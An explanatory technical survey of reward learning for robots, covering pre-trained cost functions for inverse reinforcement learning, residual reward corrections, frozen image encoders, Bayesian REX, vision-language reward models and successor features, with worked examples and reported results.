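Thirteen people drove a modified golf cart along footpaths and cycle lanes in Milton Keynes, England. More than 120 km of driving produced over 25,000 demonstrations, each roughly 10 to 15 metres long. The demonstrations overlap by 50–60%, so they contain less independent evidence than the same number of non-overlapping demonstrations would.

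The table compares three cost functions on two measures, and lower is better for both. The negative log-likelihood falls as the model gives the drivers' routes a higher probability. The modified Hausdorff distance measures how far the drivers' routes are from routes sampled from the model.

| Cost function | Negative log-likelihood | Modified Hausdorff distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hand-written | 56.402 | 0.286 |
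| Network without pre-training | 47.535 | 0.218 |
| Network with pre-training | 46.767 | 0.182 |

The demonstrations account for 8.9 of the total improvement of 9.6 in likelihood, and pre-training adds the remaining 0.8. Pre-training matters more for the distance, where it accounts for about a third of the improvement. The results have no error ranges, so the small likelihood gain from pre-training might not hold with different random starting weights.

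Both measures concern the routes people drove, but pre-training should help most elsewhere. The researchers therefore also used each cost map to classify paths as drivable or not. The drivable paths were real drives from the test set, and the others were artificial paths that ended in collisions. Precision is the share of paths classified as drivable that are drivable. Recall is the share of drivable paths classified correctly.

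The hand-written cost function had high precision but low recall, meaning it rarely approved a collision but rejected many good paths. Wulfmeier reports that in an earlier experiment on the same dataset, it approved no collisions but rejected 44% of the drivable paths. Pre-training clearly improved the network's precision. The pre-trained network came close to the precision of the hand-written function, with much higher recall. The researchers present these results as curves without summary figures, so the exact size of the gain is hard to determine.

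### Slopes, stairs and underpasses

The height rule makes predictable mistakes. It blocks slopes and underpasses that the cart could cross if they exceed the height threshold, which can happen in an underpass because the laser hits both the floor and the ceiling. It may also treat a staircase as drivable, because a staircase can stay within the threshold in each cell.

In the example maps, the pre-trained network marked the slope as drivable and the stairs as an obstacle. It also produced sharper obstacle edges and fewer false obstacles than the network without pre-training. This evidence is purely visual, with one example each of stairs, bollards, grass, an underpass and a slope. The researchers did not count how often each network handled such places correctly.

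The hand-written rule is also unlikely to explain the stairs example, because it gets stairs wrong. The demonstrations may have corrected the mistake, since stairs did appear in the data, though rarely. Wulfmeier and colleagues suggest that pre-training could also help by giving the network useful features for parts of the map away from the drives. Without it, they think, the network uses much of its capacity on the ground close to the drives. They did not test this conjecture.

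The second stage did override the hand-written costs in one respect. All the learned maps showed extra obstacles beyond about 13 metres, the length of the demonstrations. The planner sometimes entered cells at that distance and the drivers never did, so training raised the cost of those cells. Wulfmeier and colleagues see this as a way to limit how far the robot trusts its sensors. But it also means pre-training may not reliably preserve the cost of a cell that the planner visits.

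### Why a starting weight persists

A linear reward shows exactly what happens when a feature has no gradient. Suppose a feature equals 1 on stairs and 0 elsewhere, and training uses no weight decay. The gradient for its weight is

gradient for w_stairs = demonstrated visits to stairs − expected visits to stairs

If no training map contains stairs, both terms are 0 under every policy. With learning rate α, each update is therefore

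new w_stairs = old w_stairs + α × 0

The final weight equals the starting weight, however many demonstrations the learner receives.

Now suppose the robot enters a new area, where it can reach its goal by crossing either six road cells or three stair cells. Each road cell has a reward of −1. The starting weight for stairs decides the route:

| Starting weight for stairs | Total for three stair cells | Total for six road cells | Planner's choice |
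| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +0.1, from random weights | +0.3 | −6 | stairs |
| −5, from a correct prior | −15 | −6 | road |
| −1, from a prior that treats stairs as road | −3 | −6 | stairs |

The wrong prior of −1 persists, as the correct one does, because no demonstration changes it. The height rule could easily produce such a prior, because it can miss stairs. All three rewards fit the training data equally well, so a validation set drawn from the same maps would not reveal the mistake.

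The result would be different if the training maps contained stairs that the drivers avoided. Whenever the current policy crossed the stairs, the expected visits would exceed the demonstrated ones, and the weight for stairs would fall. The algorithm can therefore learn from the demonstrations to avoid stairs, even though nobody drives on them, but only if the planner might cross them.

Weight decay gradually erases the prior. If each update also multiplies the stairs weight by 0.999, a starting weight of −5 shrinks to about −1.998 after 917 updates. Three stair cells then have a slightly lower total cost than six road cells, so the planner takes the stairs. Penalising distance from the starting weights instead of from zero would avoid this.

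In a neural network, a starting reward persists only approximately, because different kinds of terrain share weights. Suppose a hidden unit h responds to rough ground. Its output is 0 on road, 0.5 on cobbles and 1 on stairs, and the pre-trained reward is

r = −1 − 4h

This gives −5 for stairs and −3 for cobbles. If the drivers cross cobbles willingly, training might reduce the 4 to 0.5. The reward for stairs then rises to −1.5, and the planner chooses three stair cells (−4.5) over six road cells (−6), even though no training map contained stairs. Sharing can also help, for example if drivers' detours around kerbs lower the reward for stairs too. Low learning rates and early stopping limit both effects.

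*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) suggests a more cautious use of hand-written rewards. Designers usually write a reward with particular situations in mind, so the method treats it as evidence of what the designer wants in those situations. In a new situation, such as unfamiliar terrain, the robot considers several rewards the designer might have meant and avoids risks. A robot that had never encountered stairs would therefore treat their cost as uncertain, whatever number the designer's rule produced.

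Later work on off-road driving has tried two other remedies. In *Learning Risk-Aware Costmaps via Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Off-Road Navigation*, Triest, Guaman Castro and colleagues (2023) train cost networks that also estimate their own uncertainty. They found that changing the vehicle's risk tolerance changed how it drove near slopes and tall grass. *How Does It Feel?* (2022) learns costs from the vehicle's experience of rough ground, without IRL, and has the same gap in its data because the vehicle never drives over impassable obstacles. The route planner therefore combines the learned map with a hand-written height map, which further training can't overwrite because it is outside the network.

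### Hand-tuned costs in Google Maps

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) also starts from a hand-written cost, on a road network with 200 million states. The cost is the predicted travel time plus hand-tuned penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads. After training on data from 110 million routes, the global driving model matched 49.6% of drivers' routes exactly, compared with 42.8% for the hand-tuned cost, a relative gain of 15.9%. The relative gain for two-wheelers such as mopeds was 24.1%. Every learned model started from the hand-tuned cost, so these gains do not show how much the starting point contributed.

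In one example, demonstrations corrected a wrong prior. A road in Nottingham had a high cost because the map data marked it as private property, but its gate was never closed, and drivers preferred it to a long, narrow detour. The largest model, which has a separate reward parameter for each road segment, learned a large positive reward that offset the error. If nobody had driven through the gate, the model would have had little or no signal to correct the cost.

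Starting values also matter because the partition function Z includes paths that loop, and it can be infinite if costs are too low. Suppose every junction offers three roads, each with cost c. There are 3ⁿ paths of n roads, each with weight exp(−cn), so the sum is finite only if 3 exp(−c) is less than 1, which means c must be greater than ln 3, or about 1.10. Random starting costs near zero would make Z infinite. The Google researchers saw large jumps in the loss when rewards came close to zero, and controlled them with careful starting values, learning rates and stopping conditions.

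### Learning a correction

Fine-tuning changes the same weights that store the prior. An alternative is to freeze the hand-written reward r₀ and learn only a correction, or residual, c:

r(s, a) = r₀(s, a) + c(s, a)

Wulfmeier and colleagues described this approach as ongoing work. If the correction is linear and its weights start at 0, terrain missing from the training maps keeps exactly its hand-written reward, r₀. Weight decay pulls the total reward towards r₀ instead of 0, so it no longer erases the prior. But an error in r₀ persists wherever there is no training signal.

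*MEReQ* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2024) starts with a robot that already has a policy and learns a linear correction with maximum entropy IRL. A person takes control whenever the robot behaves in a way they dislike, and these interventions serve as the demonstrations. The correction's weights start at 0 and are updated using the usual difference in feature counts.

If the reward behind the old policy is unknown, the method can still use the logarithm of that policy's action probabilities, the same kind of reward that GenPQR starts from. This substitute may be wrong under new dynamics, so the correction is safer to reuse when the original reward is available.

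In one test, a simulated robot arm pushed a wine bottle to a goal, and a simulated expert wanted it to push near the base. The table shows the average reward per run, where higher is better.

| Method | Average reward |
| --- | --- |
| Expert | −115.9 |
| Learned correction | −140.5 |
| Full reward learned, starting from the old policy | −214.1 |
| Full reward learned, starting from a random policy | −231.1 |

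The correction also needed fewer expert samples on average. Starting from the old policy helped much less when the method had to learn the whole reward from interventions. The comparison somewhat favours the correction, because the correction was a weighted sum of only the features on which the expert and the old policy disagreed. A designer would need to know which features those were.

*Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) directly compares learning a correction to an existing reward with fine-tuning that reward. The corrections are neural networks trained on preferences between pairs of short clips, and most of the preferences come from a program that knows the true reward. In a task where a robot arm presses a button, the starting reward was trained with AIRL on 50 demonstrations. Fine-tuning it on preferences stalled at 20% success, but freezing it and learning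 a correction reached 100%.

They found that the gradient of the fine-tuned network fell almost to zero when training switched from one loss to the other. This failure isn't inevitable, since the two-stage driving method also switches losses and worked well. But Wulfmeier and colleagues had a related problem in which the final layer of their network saturated early and slowed training, so they replaced the activation functions in the other layers.

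Performance also depended on the source of the prior. When 10% of the preference labels were wrong, the success rate on the button task was 98.8% with a hand-written prior, 46.5% with an AIRL prior and 16.0% for a standard preference method without a prior. The AIRL prior also performed poorly when feedback was scarce, which Cao and colleagues attribute to the weak guidance it gives in states far from the demonstrations. The hand-written prior used distances between the arm, the object and the goal, which are informative in every state.

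A wrong prior was less harmful here than in the stairs example, because the preferences covered the states where the prior was wrong. Cao and colleagues reversed the sign of the hand-written prior, and the correction still reached 100% success on the button task. On a door-unlocking task, though, learning was slower with the reversed prior than with no prior. For a walking robot, GPT-5 wrote a prior that gave half the maximum reward for standing still, and the correction had to cancel this before the robot could make progress.

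The correction can only range from −1 to 1, so it can't cancel a large error in the prior. If the prior gives a harmless ramp a reward of −5 and the true reward is −1, the correction would have to be 4. Cao and colleagues scale down large priors to reduce this problem. Their success rates come from policies trained alongside the reward, not from a retraining test.

### Starting from data or from an easier task

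A designer without a hand-written cost can take the starting weights from the demonstrations. *TRAIL-IRL* (2026) does this for linear rewards. It estimates the expert's policy, calculates a reward that reproduces it, and finds the closest reward that the chosen features can represent. It then tries several starting points around that reward, so the result depends less on any one of them. Unlike a hand-written cost, these starting weights contain no information about terrain missing from the demonstrations.

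Another option is to learn a reward on an easier task and continue training on the harder one. *What are the implications of Curriculum Learning strategy on IRL methods?* (Vlasenko, 2023), a bachelor's thesis from Delft University of Technology, gives a small example. The agent crosses a grid to reach a target and collects a positive or negative reward on each new tile. Vlasenko trained AIRL on a 5 × 5 grid for 200,000 steps and then on a 10 × 10 grid for 800,000 steps. AIRL trained this way approached its final performance about twice as fast as AIRL trained only on the larger grid.

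The easier task also helped when demonstrations were scarce. With 50 expert steps from each grid, AIRL did better than with 50 steps from the large grid alone, and about as well as with 100 steps from the large grid. The mixed data also totalled 100 steps, so replacing large-grid demonstrations with ones from the easier task is useful mainly if those are easier to collect.

Other sequences of tasks did not work as well. Starting with very short episodes and gradually lengthening them slowed learning, and starting with simpler patterns of tile rewards made no significant difference. Vlasenko carried over both the policy and the reward network from the small grid, so the experiments do not show which produced the gain. A test that kept the pre-trained reward network but restarted the policy from random weights would separate their effects.

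## Features learned from unlabelled data and large models

A hand-written cost function gives a reward network sensible starting values, but writing one is hard when the input is a camera image or a game screen. Tucker, Gleave and Russell (2018) point out in *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games* that the input from an Atari game, after the usual preprocessing, consists of 28,224 numbers (four greyscale frames of 84 × 84 pixels), compared with 376 for a simulated humanoid robot. A network that learns a reward directly from so many inputs can fit a few demonstrations in many ways.

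Another option is to pre-train the features without any reward:

1. Train a network called an encoder, φ, to turn each observation into a short list of numbers. The training task needs no reward labels. For example, a second network may have to redraw the image from those numbers.
2. Freeze the encoder, or let later training adjust it (fine-tuning).
3. Fit a small reward model on top of φ(s), using demonstrations or other information about the reward.

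With a frozen encoder φ and a linear top layer, the reward is w · φ(s), so an encoder with 64 outputs leaves only 64 weights to learn. But if two states have the same φ(s), every reward built on the frozen encoder must give them the same value. Fine-tuning the encoder can recover the distinction, though this means fitting many more weights to the same data.

### What each objective keeps

*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) combines four training objectives because each favours different features. The last column of the table lists the information that features can omit without hurting performance on each objective.

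| Objective | Prediction task | Features it favours | What it may lose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reconstruction | the image, from φ(s) | whatever covers many pixels | small objects |
| Inverse dynamics | the action, from φ of two consecutive states | the agent's own movement | things the agent can't affect |
| Forward dynamics | the next state, from φ(s) and the action | short-term changes | details with no effect on what happens next |
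| Time between frames | the number of steps between two frames of a demonstration | long-term progress | things that don't change steadily |

In practice, Brown and colleagues' forward model predicts the next encoding instead of the next image. An encoder that outputs the same numbers for every state would satisfy this objective perfectly but be useless, and the other objectives rule it out. The time objective could be solved just by reading a clock on the screen. In Breakout, many of the learned features did behave like a measure of elapsed time.

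None of the four objectives in the table refers to the reward, so they can all miss features that the reward depends on. Suppose a small warning light in the yard switches on at random, and the robot must stay out of the dock while it is on. The light covers few pixels, the robot can't affect it, it doesn't change how the robot moves, and it doesn't indicate how much time has passed. An encoder with limited capacity could leave the light out of its features and still do well on every objective.

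### A ball of four pixels

Reconstruction can also drop an object at the centre of the task. Suppose a game frame has 84 × 84 = 7,056 pixels, with brightness between 0 and 1. The ball covers four pixels and differs from the background by 1. The whole background also varies in brightness from frame to frame, typically by 0.05. The squared error from ignoring each one is

ignoring the ball: 4 × 1² = 4

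ignoring the background's brightness: 7,056 × 0.05² ≈ 17.6

An encoder that can store either the brightness or the ball's position, but not both, reduces its error more by storing the brightness. A paddle hit and a near miss then have the same encoding. If the player earns a point only for a hit, no reward model on top of the frozen encoder can distinguish the two, however many demonstrations it receives.

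Tucker and colleagues ran into this problem. With many standard autoencoders (encoders trained by reconstruction), the ball or paddle often vanished from the redrawn image. They designed a "pixel-class" autoencoder that relies on simple games having few colours. It predicts which of a few classes each pixel belongs to, and each class has its own learned average brightness. On Pong, it drew the moving ball much more sharply than a conventional autoencoder, although the two had similar mean squared errors. The average error is therefore a poor check on whether an encoder has kept the objects that determine the reward.

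### Autoencoders in adversarial IRL

Tucker and colleagues used the pixel-class autoencoder with AIRL. They trained the autoencoder on frames from random play and gave its output to the reward network. The policy still received the raw images, because the learner can generate as much experience as it needs, while expert demonstrations are scarce. Each game had eight demonstrations, all from a policy trained on the true score.

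In the first game, Catcher, a paddle catches falling blocks. The best versions of the method performed about as well as the expert, but the autoencoder made no difference. Training the discriminator on more of the learner's past behaviour improved performance most. Tucker and colleagues suggest that Catcher's images may be too simple for an encoder to help.

On Enduro, an Atari racing game, plain AIRL scored zero, the same as random play. With the larger training set, the method scored some points with and without the autoencoder. The learned policies accelerated and stayed on the road but didn't avoid other cars, and they scored far below the expert, who scored more than 400.

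The autoencoder reduced overfitting on Enduro. Tucker and colleagues measured how often the discriminator wrongly rejected new trajectories from the same expert. It made this mistake less often with encoded images and 1,024 training frames than with raw images and about 16 times as many frames. But the larger training set improved the policy more than the encoding did, so less overfitting did not necessarily mean better play. Tucker and colleagues write in their discussion that the autoencoder "substantially improved performance", but their results on the two games do not support this.

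Part of the problem may be that the training frames come from random play, which rarely reaches the situations that a good player faces. Tucker and colleagues suggest retraining the autoencoder on frames from the improving policy. In the thesis *On the Scalability of Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning in High-Dimensional State Spaces*, Maathuis (2020) tried three types of autoencoder with AIRL on Catcher, Pong and Freeway. Maathuis concludes that autoencoders could be useful when the state space is relatively complex, but can also get in the way of learning the reward. Both studies judged the reward only by the policy it produced, so neither measured the reward's accuracy.

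### Bayesian REX: ranked demonstrations and frozen features

Brown and colleagues' method, Bayesian reward extrapolation (Bayesian REX), uses a different kind of data. It learns from demonstrations that someone has ranked from worst to best, and none of them has to be good. With a frozen encoder and a linear reward, the total reward of a demonstration τ is w · Φ(τ), where Φ(τ) is the sum of φ(s) over its states. The model then gives the probability that demonstration j ranks above demonstration i:

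P(j above i) = exp(w · Φ(j)) / (exp(w · Φ(i)) + exp(w · Φ(j)))

This formula involves no policy or dynamics, so the learner never has to solve the decision process. It computes each Φ(τ) once and stores it, so scoring 12 demonstrations with 64 features under new weights takes only 768 multiplications.

Because this is so cheap, the method can collect many plausible rewards instead of a single best one. It does so by Markov chain Monte Carlo sampling:

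1. Start with random weights w of length 1.
2. Add a little random noise to them and rescale the result to length 1.
3. Accept the new weights if they make the rankings more likely. Otherwise, accept them with a probability equal to the ratio of the new likelihood to the old one.
4. Record the current weights and repeat.

The recorded weights approximate the posterior distribution, which shows how plausible each reward is given the rankings. Generating 100,000 samples took about five minutes on a laptop. Standard Bayesian IRL has to train a policy for every candidate reward, which took more than 10 hours for one sample in these games.

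In small grid worlds with known features, Bayesian REX's performance depended on the rankings. With 30 ranked demonstrations from random behaviour, it lost 0.006 in true return, the same as Bayesian IRL with 30 optimal demonstrations. When both methods received only optimal demonstrations, Brown and colleagues had to create rankings by placing random behaviour below the expert's. Bayesian REX then lost 0.034, compared with 0.006 for Bayesian IRL.

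### Scores with and without the self-supervised losses

For the Atari experiments, Brown and colleagues pre-trained the encoder on the same 12 demonstrations that they used to learn the reward. The demonstrations came from partly trained policies and were ranked by true game score. They trained the encoder with the four self-supervised objectives and a ranking loss, which trains the features to predict which of two clips comes from the better demonstration. All the prediction networks except the image decoder had a single layer, to encourage features that a linear reward could use.

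The table shows the average score of a new policy trained on the mean of the sampled rewards, for encoders trained with different losses. T-REX is an earlier method that trains a whole reward network on rankings. GAIL can't use rankings, so it received 10 demonstrations about as good as the best of the ranked ones.

| Game | Best demonstration | Self-supervised losses only | Ranking loss only | Both | T-REX | GAIL |
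| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 180 | 3,817 | 5,505 | 3,336 | 356 |
| Breakout | 32 | 360 | 390 | 391 | 221 | 0.3 |
| Enduro | 84 | 0 | 473 | 488 | 587 | 0.3 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 674 | 675 | 735 | 747 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 391 | 1,482 | 1,119 | 1,033 | 370 |

With both kinds of loss, the policy beat the best demonstration in every game. Bayesian REX fixes the reward before it trains any policy, so the scores also show that a new policy can learn from the reward, at least in the original game.

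The self-supervised losses were not enough on their own. In three of the five games, the resulting policy scored below the best demonstration, and on Enduro it scored zero. Adding these losses to the ranking loss clearly raised the score on Beam Rider, made little difference on Breakout and Enduro, and lowered the score on Space Invaders. The ranking loss, which uses information about the reward, was therefore the most useful part of the pre-training. Each score is an average over 30 games, which doesn't capture the variation between training runs, so the smaller differences may be noise.

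Averaging over the samples mattered more on Enduro, where the mean reward led to a score of 488 and the single most probable reward to only 135. (The paper's appendix appears to swap these two labels, so the table follows its main results.)

### A policy that does nothing

The samples can also show when a reward is uncertain. In the Beam Rider demonstrations, better players also survived longer, so the rankings alone could not show whether shooting enemies or merely surviving was good. Suppose there are two features, which add 0.01 for each step survived and 1 for each enemy hit. The worse demonstration lasts 1,000 steps with 5 hits, and the better one lasts 1,400 steps with 12 hits. Three sets of weights explain the ranking well, but they disagree about a player who does nothing for 100,000 steps:

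| Weight on survival | Weight on hits | Probability of the correct ranking | Return for doing nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 98.2% | 1,000 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 99.97% | 600 |
| −0.3 | 0.95 | 99.6% | −300 |

A policy with a high average predicted return can still be risky if its lowest predicted returns are very poor. Brown and colleagues found this with a policy that never acted and survived until the game timed out. Its average predicted return was 102.5, compared with 57.6 for a competent policy, but the fifth percentile of its predicted returns was −1,557, compared with 31.5 for the competent policy.

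The warning is less reliable in other games. In Breakout, the fifth percentile was −370 for a policy with a true score of 401 and 1.0 for a policy that never released the ball. The good policy looked riskier because it hit bricks that no demonstration had reached. In Seaquest, doing nothing looked good even at the fifth percentile. Adding one ranked example of doing nothing fixed this error, and adding one example of each policy fixed the error in Breakout.

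The sampling covers only the last layer of weights. If the encoder's features omit the ball, every sampled reward ignores it, and the samples may agree while all being wrong. Brown and colleagues state that their bounds depend on good pre-trained features, and they leave detecting missing features to future work.

### Rewarding DINO: frozen vision features and known rewards

Encoders trained on huge collections of images are now widely available, so a designer may not need to train one. In *Rewarding DINO*, Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026) tested whether such an encoder keeps enough detail for a reward. They used the 21-million-parameter version of DINOv3, a vision model, and a small language model that encodes a written goal such as opening a door. Both models stay frozen, while a small trained network combines the goal with two camera images and outputs one score.

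Krack and colleagues collected training data from simulated robot tasks, mostly from the Meta-World+ benchmark, that already had hand-written reward functions. They recorded 770 trajectories containing 169,018 distinct steps. They mixed expert and random behaviour because a reward learned only from successful runs may be unreliable in the states that an untrained policy visits.

The network learns to put pairs of states in the right order instead of reproducing the reward values. If state 0 has a higher true reward than state 1, and the network gives them scores s₀ and s₁, the loss is

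log(1 + exp(−(s₀ − s₁) / T))

where T is a constant that controls how sharply the loss penalises a wrong order. This allows tasks with different reward scales to share one network. But the correct order of states does not guarantee the correct policy. The earlier reward of −3 for paving and −4 for mud has the right order, yet it sends the robot through the mud.

On new trajectories from the training tasks, the network ordered more than 80% of pairs correctly when their true rewards differed by 6% to 70% of the task's range. Krack and colleagues chose the best camera view and wording for each task, so this figure is somewhat optimistic. Rewording the goal reduced accuracy by only 0.002.

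The network did much worse on an unseen task, closing a drawer, although its training tasks included opening one. The share of correctly ordered pairs fell from 0.93 to 0.51, about the same as guessing. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation within each trajectory that ranges from −1 to 1, fell from 0.82 to 0.47. Krack and colleagues attribute the drop to the true reward for closing the drawer being nearly always zero during random behaviour, while the network's scores keep varying. On expert trajectories alone, tau fell only from 0.94 to 0.72. This was a fairly mild test of generalisation, because the scene was familiar and the task was the reverse of one in the training set.

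Krack and colleagues also trained new policies on eight of the training tasks, using the true success signal as the reward and the network's score as a shaping potential. With this shaping, the policies solved most of the tasks they could not solve with the success signal alone, but no reward was enough for the hardest task, an assembly. Shaping is a sensible use of an imperfect score because it preserves the optimal policy, though that guarantee is weaker here because the camera images may hide part of the state. The experiment shows that the score can speed up learning, but not that it could replace the true reward.

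### Demo2Reward: changing the instruction

A vision–language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, can judge success without new training. The designer describes the task, shows the model a video and asks whether the robot succeeded. But Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) found in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* that the model often reported success too early on a task that involved fitting a nut onto a peg. A policy trained on its answers collected more and more reward without ever completing the task.

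Their method, Demo2Reward, leaves the model's weights alone and improves the description of the task. It needs a few successful demonstrations (three per task in simulation and ten on a real robot), with labels that show when the task was complete:

1. Cut each demonstration into clips that start at the beginning and end at every possible step, so that most clips show an unfinished task.
2. Ask the model to judge the clips with the current instruction.
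3. Give some of its mistakes to a second vision–language model, which writes a new instruction.
4. Keep the new instruction if it scores better, and repeat for 100 steps.

The score is

(share of unfinished clips judged correctly) + 0.01 × (share of finished clips judged correctly)

The second weight is small because false successes are more dangerous than missed ones, since a policy can learn to exploit them. On a can-moving task, the search reduced false successes from 26.1% to 0%, but it also reduced recognition of real successes from 100% to 68.8%. The score rose from 0.749 to 1.007, only slightly above the 1.000 for an instruction that makes the model reject every clip. The search can get stuck on such an instruction, so Gumbsch and colleagues run it ten times and keep the best result.

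These percentages come from the same three demonstrations that guided the search, so error rates on new videos may be higher. Training a policy is a better test. On four simulated tasks, policies trained with Demo2Reward succeeded more often than those trained with other vision–language rewards, with gains of up to 40%. Even policies trained with the true rewards peaked at about 60–80% success. On a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot, Demo2Reward matched a hand-written success test. After about 100 attempts, the robot's success rate was 20% higher with Demo2Reward than with the original instruction. In all these tests, the policies learned directly from demonstrations as well as from the reward.

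The method searches for a separate instruction for each task, and the experiments did not test any instruction on an unseen task. Some instructions look fragile. One described a blue stick as red, apparently because that matched the model's interpretation of the image. Gumbsch and colleagues warn that an instruction could overfit to the demonstrations if the visual conditions change.

### Where the reward information comes from

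All these methods produce a reward from pre-trained features or models, but only some of them infer it from demonstrations.

| Method | Data about the task | Does it infer a reward from demonstrations? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIRL with an autoencoder | expert demonstrations | Yes |
| Bayesian REX | demonstrations and their ranking | Yes, but mainly from the ranking |
| Rewarding DINO | hand-written reward functions | No, it learns to approximate them from images |
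| Demo2Reward | an instruction and demonstrations with success labels | No, it adapts a model that can already judge success |

*Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes how IRL and progress models differ in purpose. IRL infers a reward that explains what the demonstrator did, while a progress model scores how much of the task is complete. A progress model can judge a robot that uses a different method from the demonstrator's, but it won't detect a preference that is missing from both the labels and the instruction. If the driver in the yard avoids mud and the instruction only mentions reaching the dock, a progress model has no basis for penalising mud.

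Large models can also support IRL itself. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, November 2026), a survey of 114 methods, describes GIFT, which learns a maximum entropy IRL reward and uses a language model's account of the demonstrator's intent to transfer that reward to new scenes. Most of the surveyed methods learn from other signals, such as success labels, elapsed time or preferences.

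### Freezing or fine-tuning a large model

Wang and colleagues directly compared a frozen model with a fine-tuned one. Their progress benchmark, released in October 2026, contains 3,156 recordings of a real robot handling parcels or scanning and storing medicine bottles. People marked the stages of each task and the robot's mistakes. The progress model, REMORA, adds a memory of earlier images and a small prediction network to a large pre-trained model.

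On the parcel task, freezing the large model gave slightly better results on all four measures. The average error was 1.10% of the task's length, compared with 1.15% after fine-tuning, and training took 40 hours instead of 66. This is good evidence that freezing saves computation, but weak evidence that it improves accuracy. Only one of the 196 test recordings contained a mistake, so the test mostly covered steady progress.

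The bottle task was harder, with mistakes in 25 of 120 test recordings, but Wang and colleagues did not repeat the comparison there. They did find that the error depended heavily on the final step, which turns REMORA's output into a single estimate of progress. REMORA outputs a probability for each level of progress, and these probabilities may have several peaks when the images are ambiguous. Taking the median gave an average error of 6.0%, while choosing the peak closest to the previous estimate reduced it to 3.3%. An earlier model, SARM, had an error of 3.5% but ordered the moments within each recording more accurately than REMORA.

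### How large-model rewards perform on real robot videos

Liang and colleagues ran the broadest test of these models, evaluating 27 reward models on 1,117 videos of real robots. The videos covered 52 tasks and included natural failures. The models tested included general models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, but not Rewarding DINO or Demo2Reward.

The table shows three measures for some of the models. The first is the correlation between the score and elapsed time in successful runs, which researchers often use as a measure of quality. The second is the rank agreement between final scores and how much of the task the robot completed. The third is an F1 score for detecting setbacks such as a dropped object, which is high only if the model detects most setbacks and raises few false alarms. The general models received each video as a sequence of frames.

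| Model | Correlation with time | Agreement on final outcome | Detection of setbacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elapsed time alone, without the video | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.898 | 0.695 | 0.366 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.929 | 0.646 | 0.354 |
| Flora-Rewarder-27B | 0.915 | 0.572 | 0.252 |
| VLAC-Cut-30B | 0.695 | 0.261 | 0.272 |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.807 | 0.314 | 0.072 |

A score that simply increased with elapsed time would get a perfect result on the first measure, so a high correlation with time is weak evidence that a model understands the task. The best models are useful for comparing finished attempts. GPT-6.1 Sol gave its highest score to the most complete attempt at a task at least three-quarters of the time, compared with less than half for a random choice.

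The models are much less reliable during an attempt. GPT-6.1 Sol detected only 24% of setbacks from whole videos, although 74% of the setbacks it reported were real. When it compared two frames at a time, it detected 36%, but only a third of its reports were correct. General models detected dropped objects more readily than objects placed in the wrong location, which can look like progress. None of the models could report that the camera view was insufficient to judge the task. Larger versions of the same model performed about as well as smaller ones, so scale alone may not fix these problems.

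The importance of these errors depends on how the reward is used. Choosing the best of several finished attempts only requires ranking them correctly, which the strongest models often do. Training a policy is more demanding, because training favours any behaviour that scores highly, including behaviour that the model scores too highly. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment called CriticHack, in which training a policy against a frozen learned reward could increase both the robot's successes and the number of times it handled the wrong object.

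## Pre-training on other tasks

Rewards or demonstrations from many tasks can show which properties tend to matter and how much their weights vary. If a robot's earlier rewards in a yard depended on mud, slopes and parcels but never on the colour of the gate, its next reward will probably follow the same pattern. Features learned without any reward can miss this pattern, and a hand-written cost function describes only one task.

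### Successor features

The feature expectations of a policy make it easy to score that policy under new weights, but only from the start state. Successor features extend the idea to every state and action. Suppose the reward is w · φ(s, a, s′), and let φ_t be the features of the transition at step t. The successor features of a policy π are

ψ(s, a) = E[φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + …]

where the agent takes action a in state s and follows π afterwards. The value of the action is then

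Q(s, a) = w · ψ(s, a)

*Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) introduced them as a generalisation of Dayan's successor representation, which counts discounted future visits to individual states. They satisfy the same kind of equation as ordinary values, with features in place of the reward:

ψ(s, a) = average of [φ(s, a, s′) + γψ(s′, a′)]

where a′ is the action that π takes in s′. Any method that learns values can therefore learn ψ.

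At the gate of the yard, with the features in the order (paving, mud), ψ is (0, 1.9) for the muddy route and (3.439, 0) for the paved one. If the robot is fitted with tracks and the weights become (−1, −1.5), the dot product of ψ and the weights is −2.85 for the muddy route and −3.44 for the paved one. The muddy route is now better, and finding this required no new planning.

These are the values of old policies, which may all be suboptimal for the new weights. In *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*, Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2018) combine the old policies. In each state, the agent scores every action under every old policy and takes the action with the highest score. If the scores are exact, the resulting policy is at least as good as the best old policy, and it can be better than all of them, for example by following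 one through the first half of a yard and another through the second.

### How BASIS infers new weights

Abdulhai, Jaques and Levine (2022), in *Basis for Intentions*, use successor features for IRL. Their method, BASIS, starts with ordinary reinforcement learning on several tasks that share the same states and dynamics but have different known rewards. A network learns one set of features φ and one set of successor features ψ for all the tasks, while each task k has its own weight vector w_k. Training combines three losses:

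- The reward loss makes w_k · φ(s, a) match the reward that the agent received.
- The value loss makes w_k · ψ(s, a) satisfy the soft value equation for task k.
- The consistency loss makes ψ(s, a) match φ(s, a) + γψ(s′, a′).

The reward loss is the main difference from reward-free pre-training. If a property affects the reward in any training task, φ must include it or the predicted rewards will be wrong.

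BASIS then receives demonstrations from an expert with an unknown reward:

1. Keep the pre-trained φ and ψ, and set the new weights w to the average of the training tasks' weights.
2. Adjust w and ψ to make the expert's actions more likely, where the probability of action a is proportional to exp(w · ψ(s, a)).
3. Adjust ψ to keep it consistent with φ, and repeat.
4. Return w · φ(s, a) as the learned reward.

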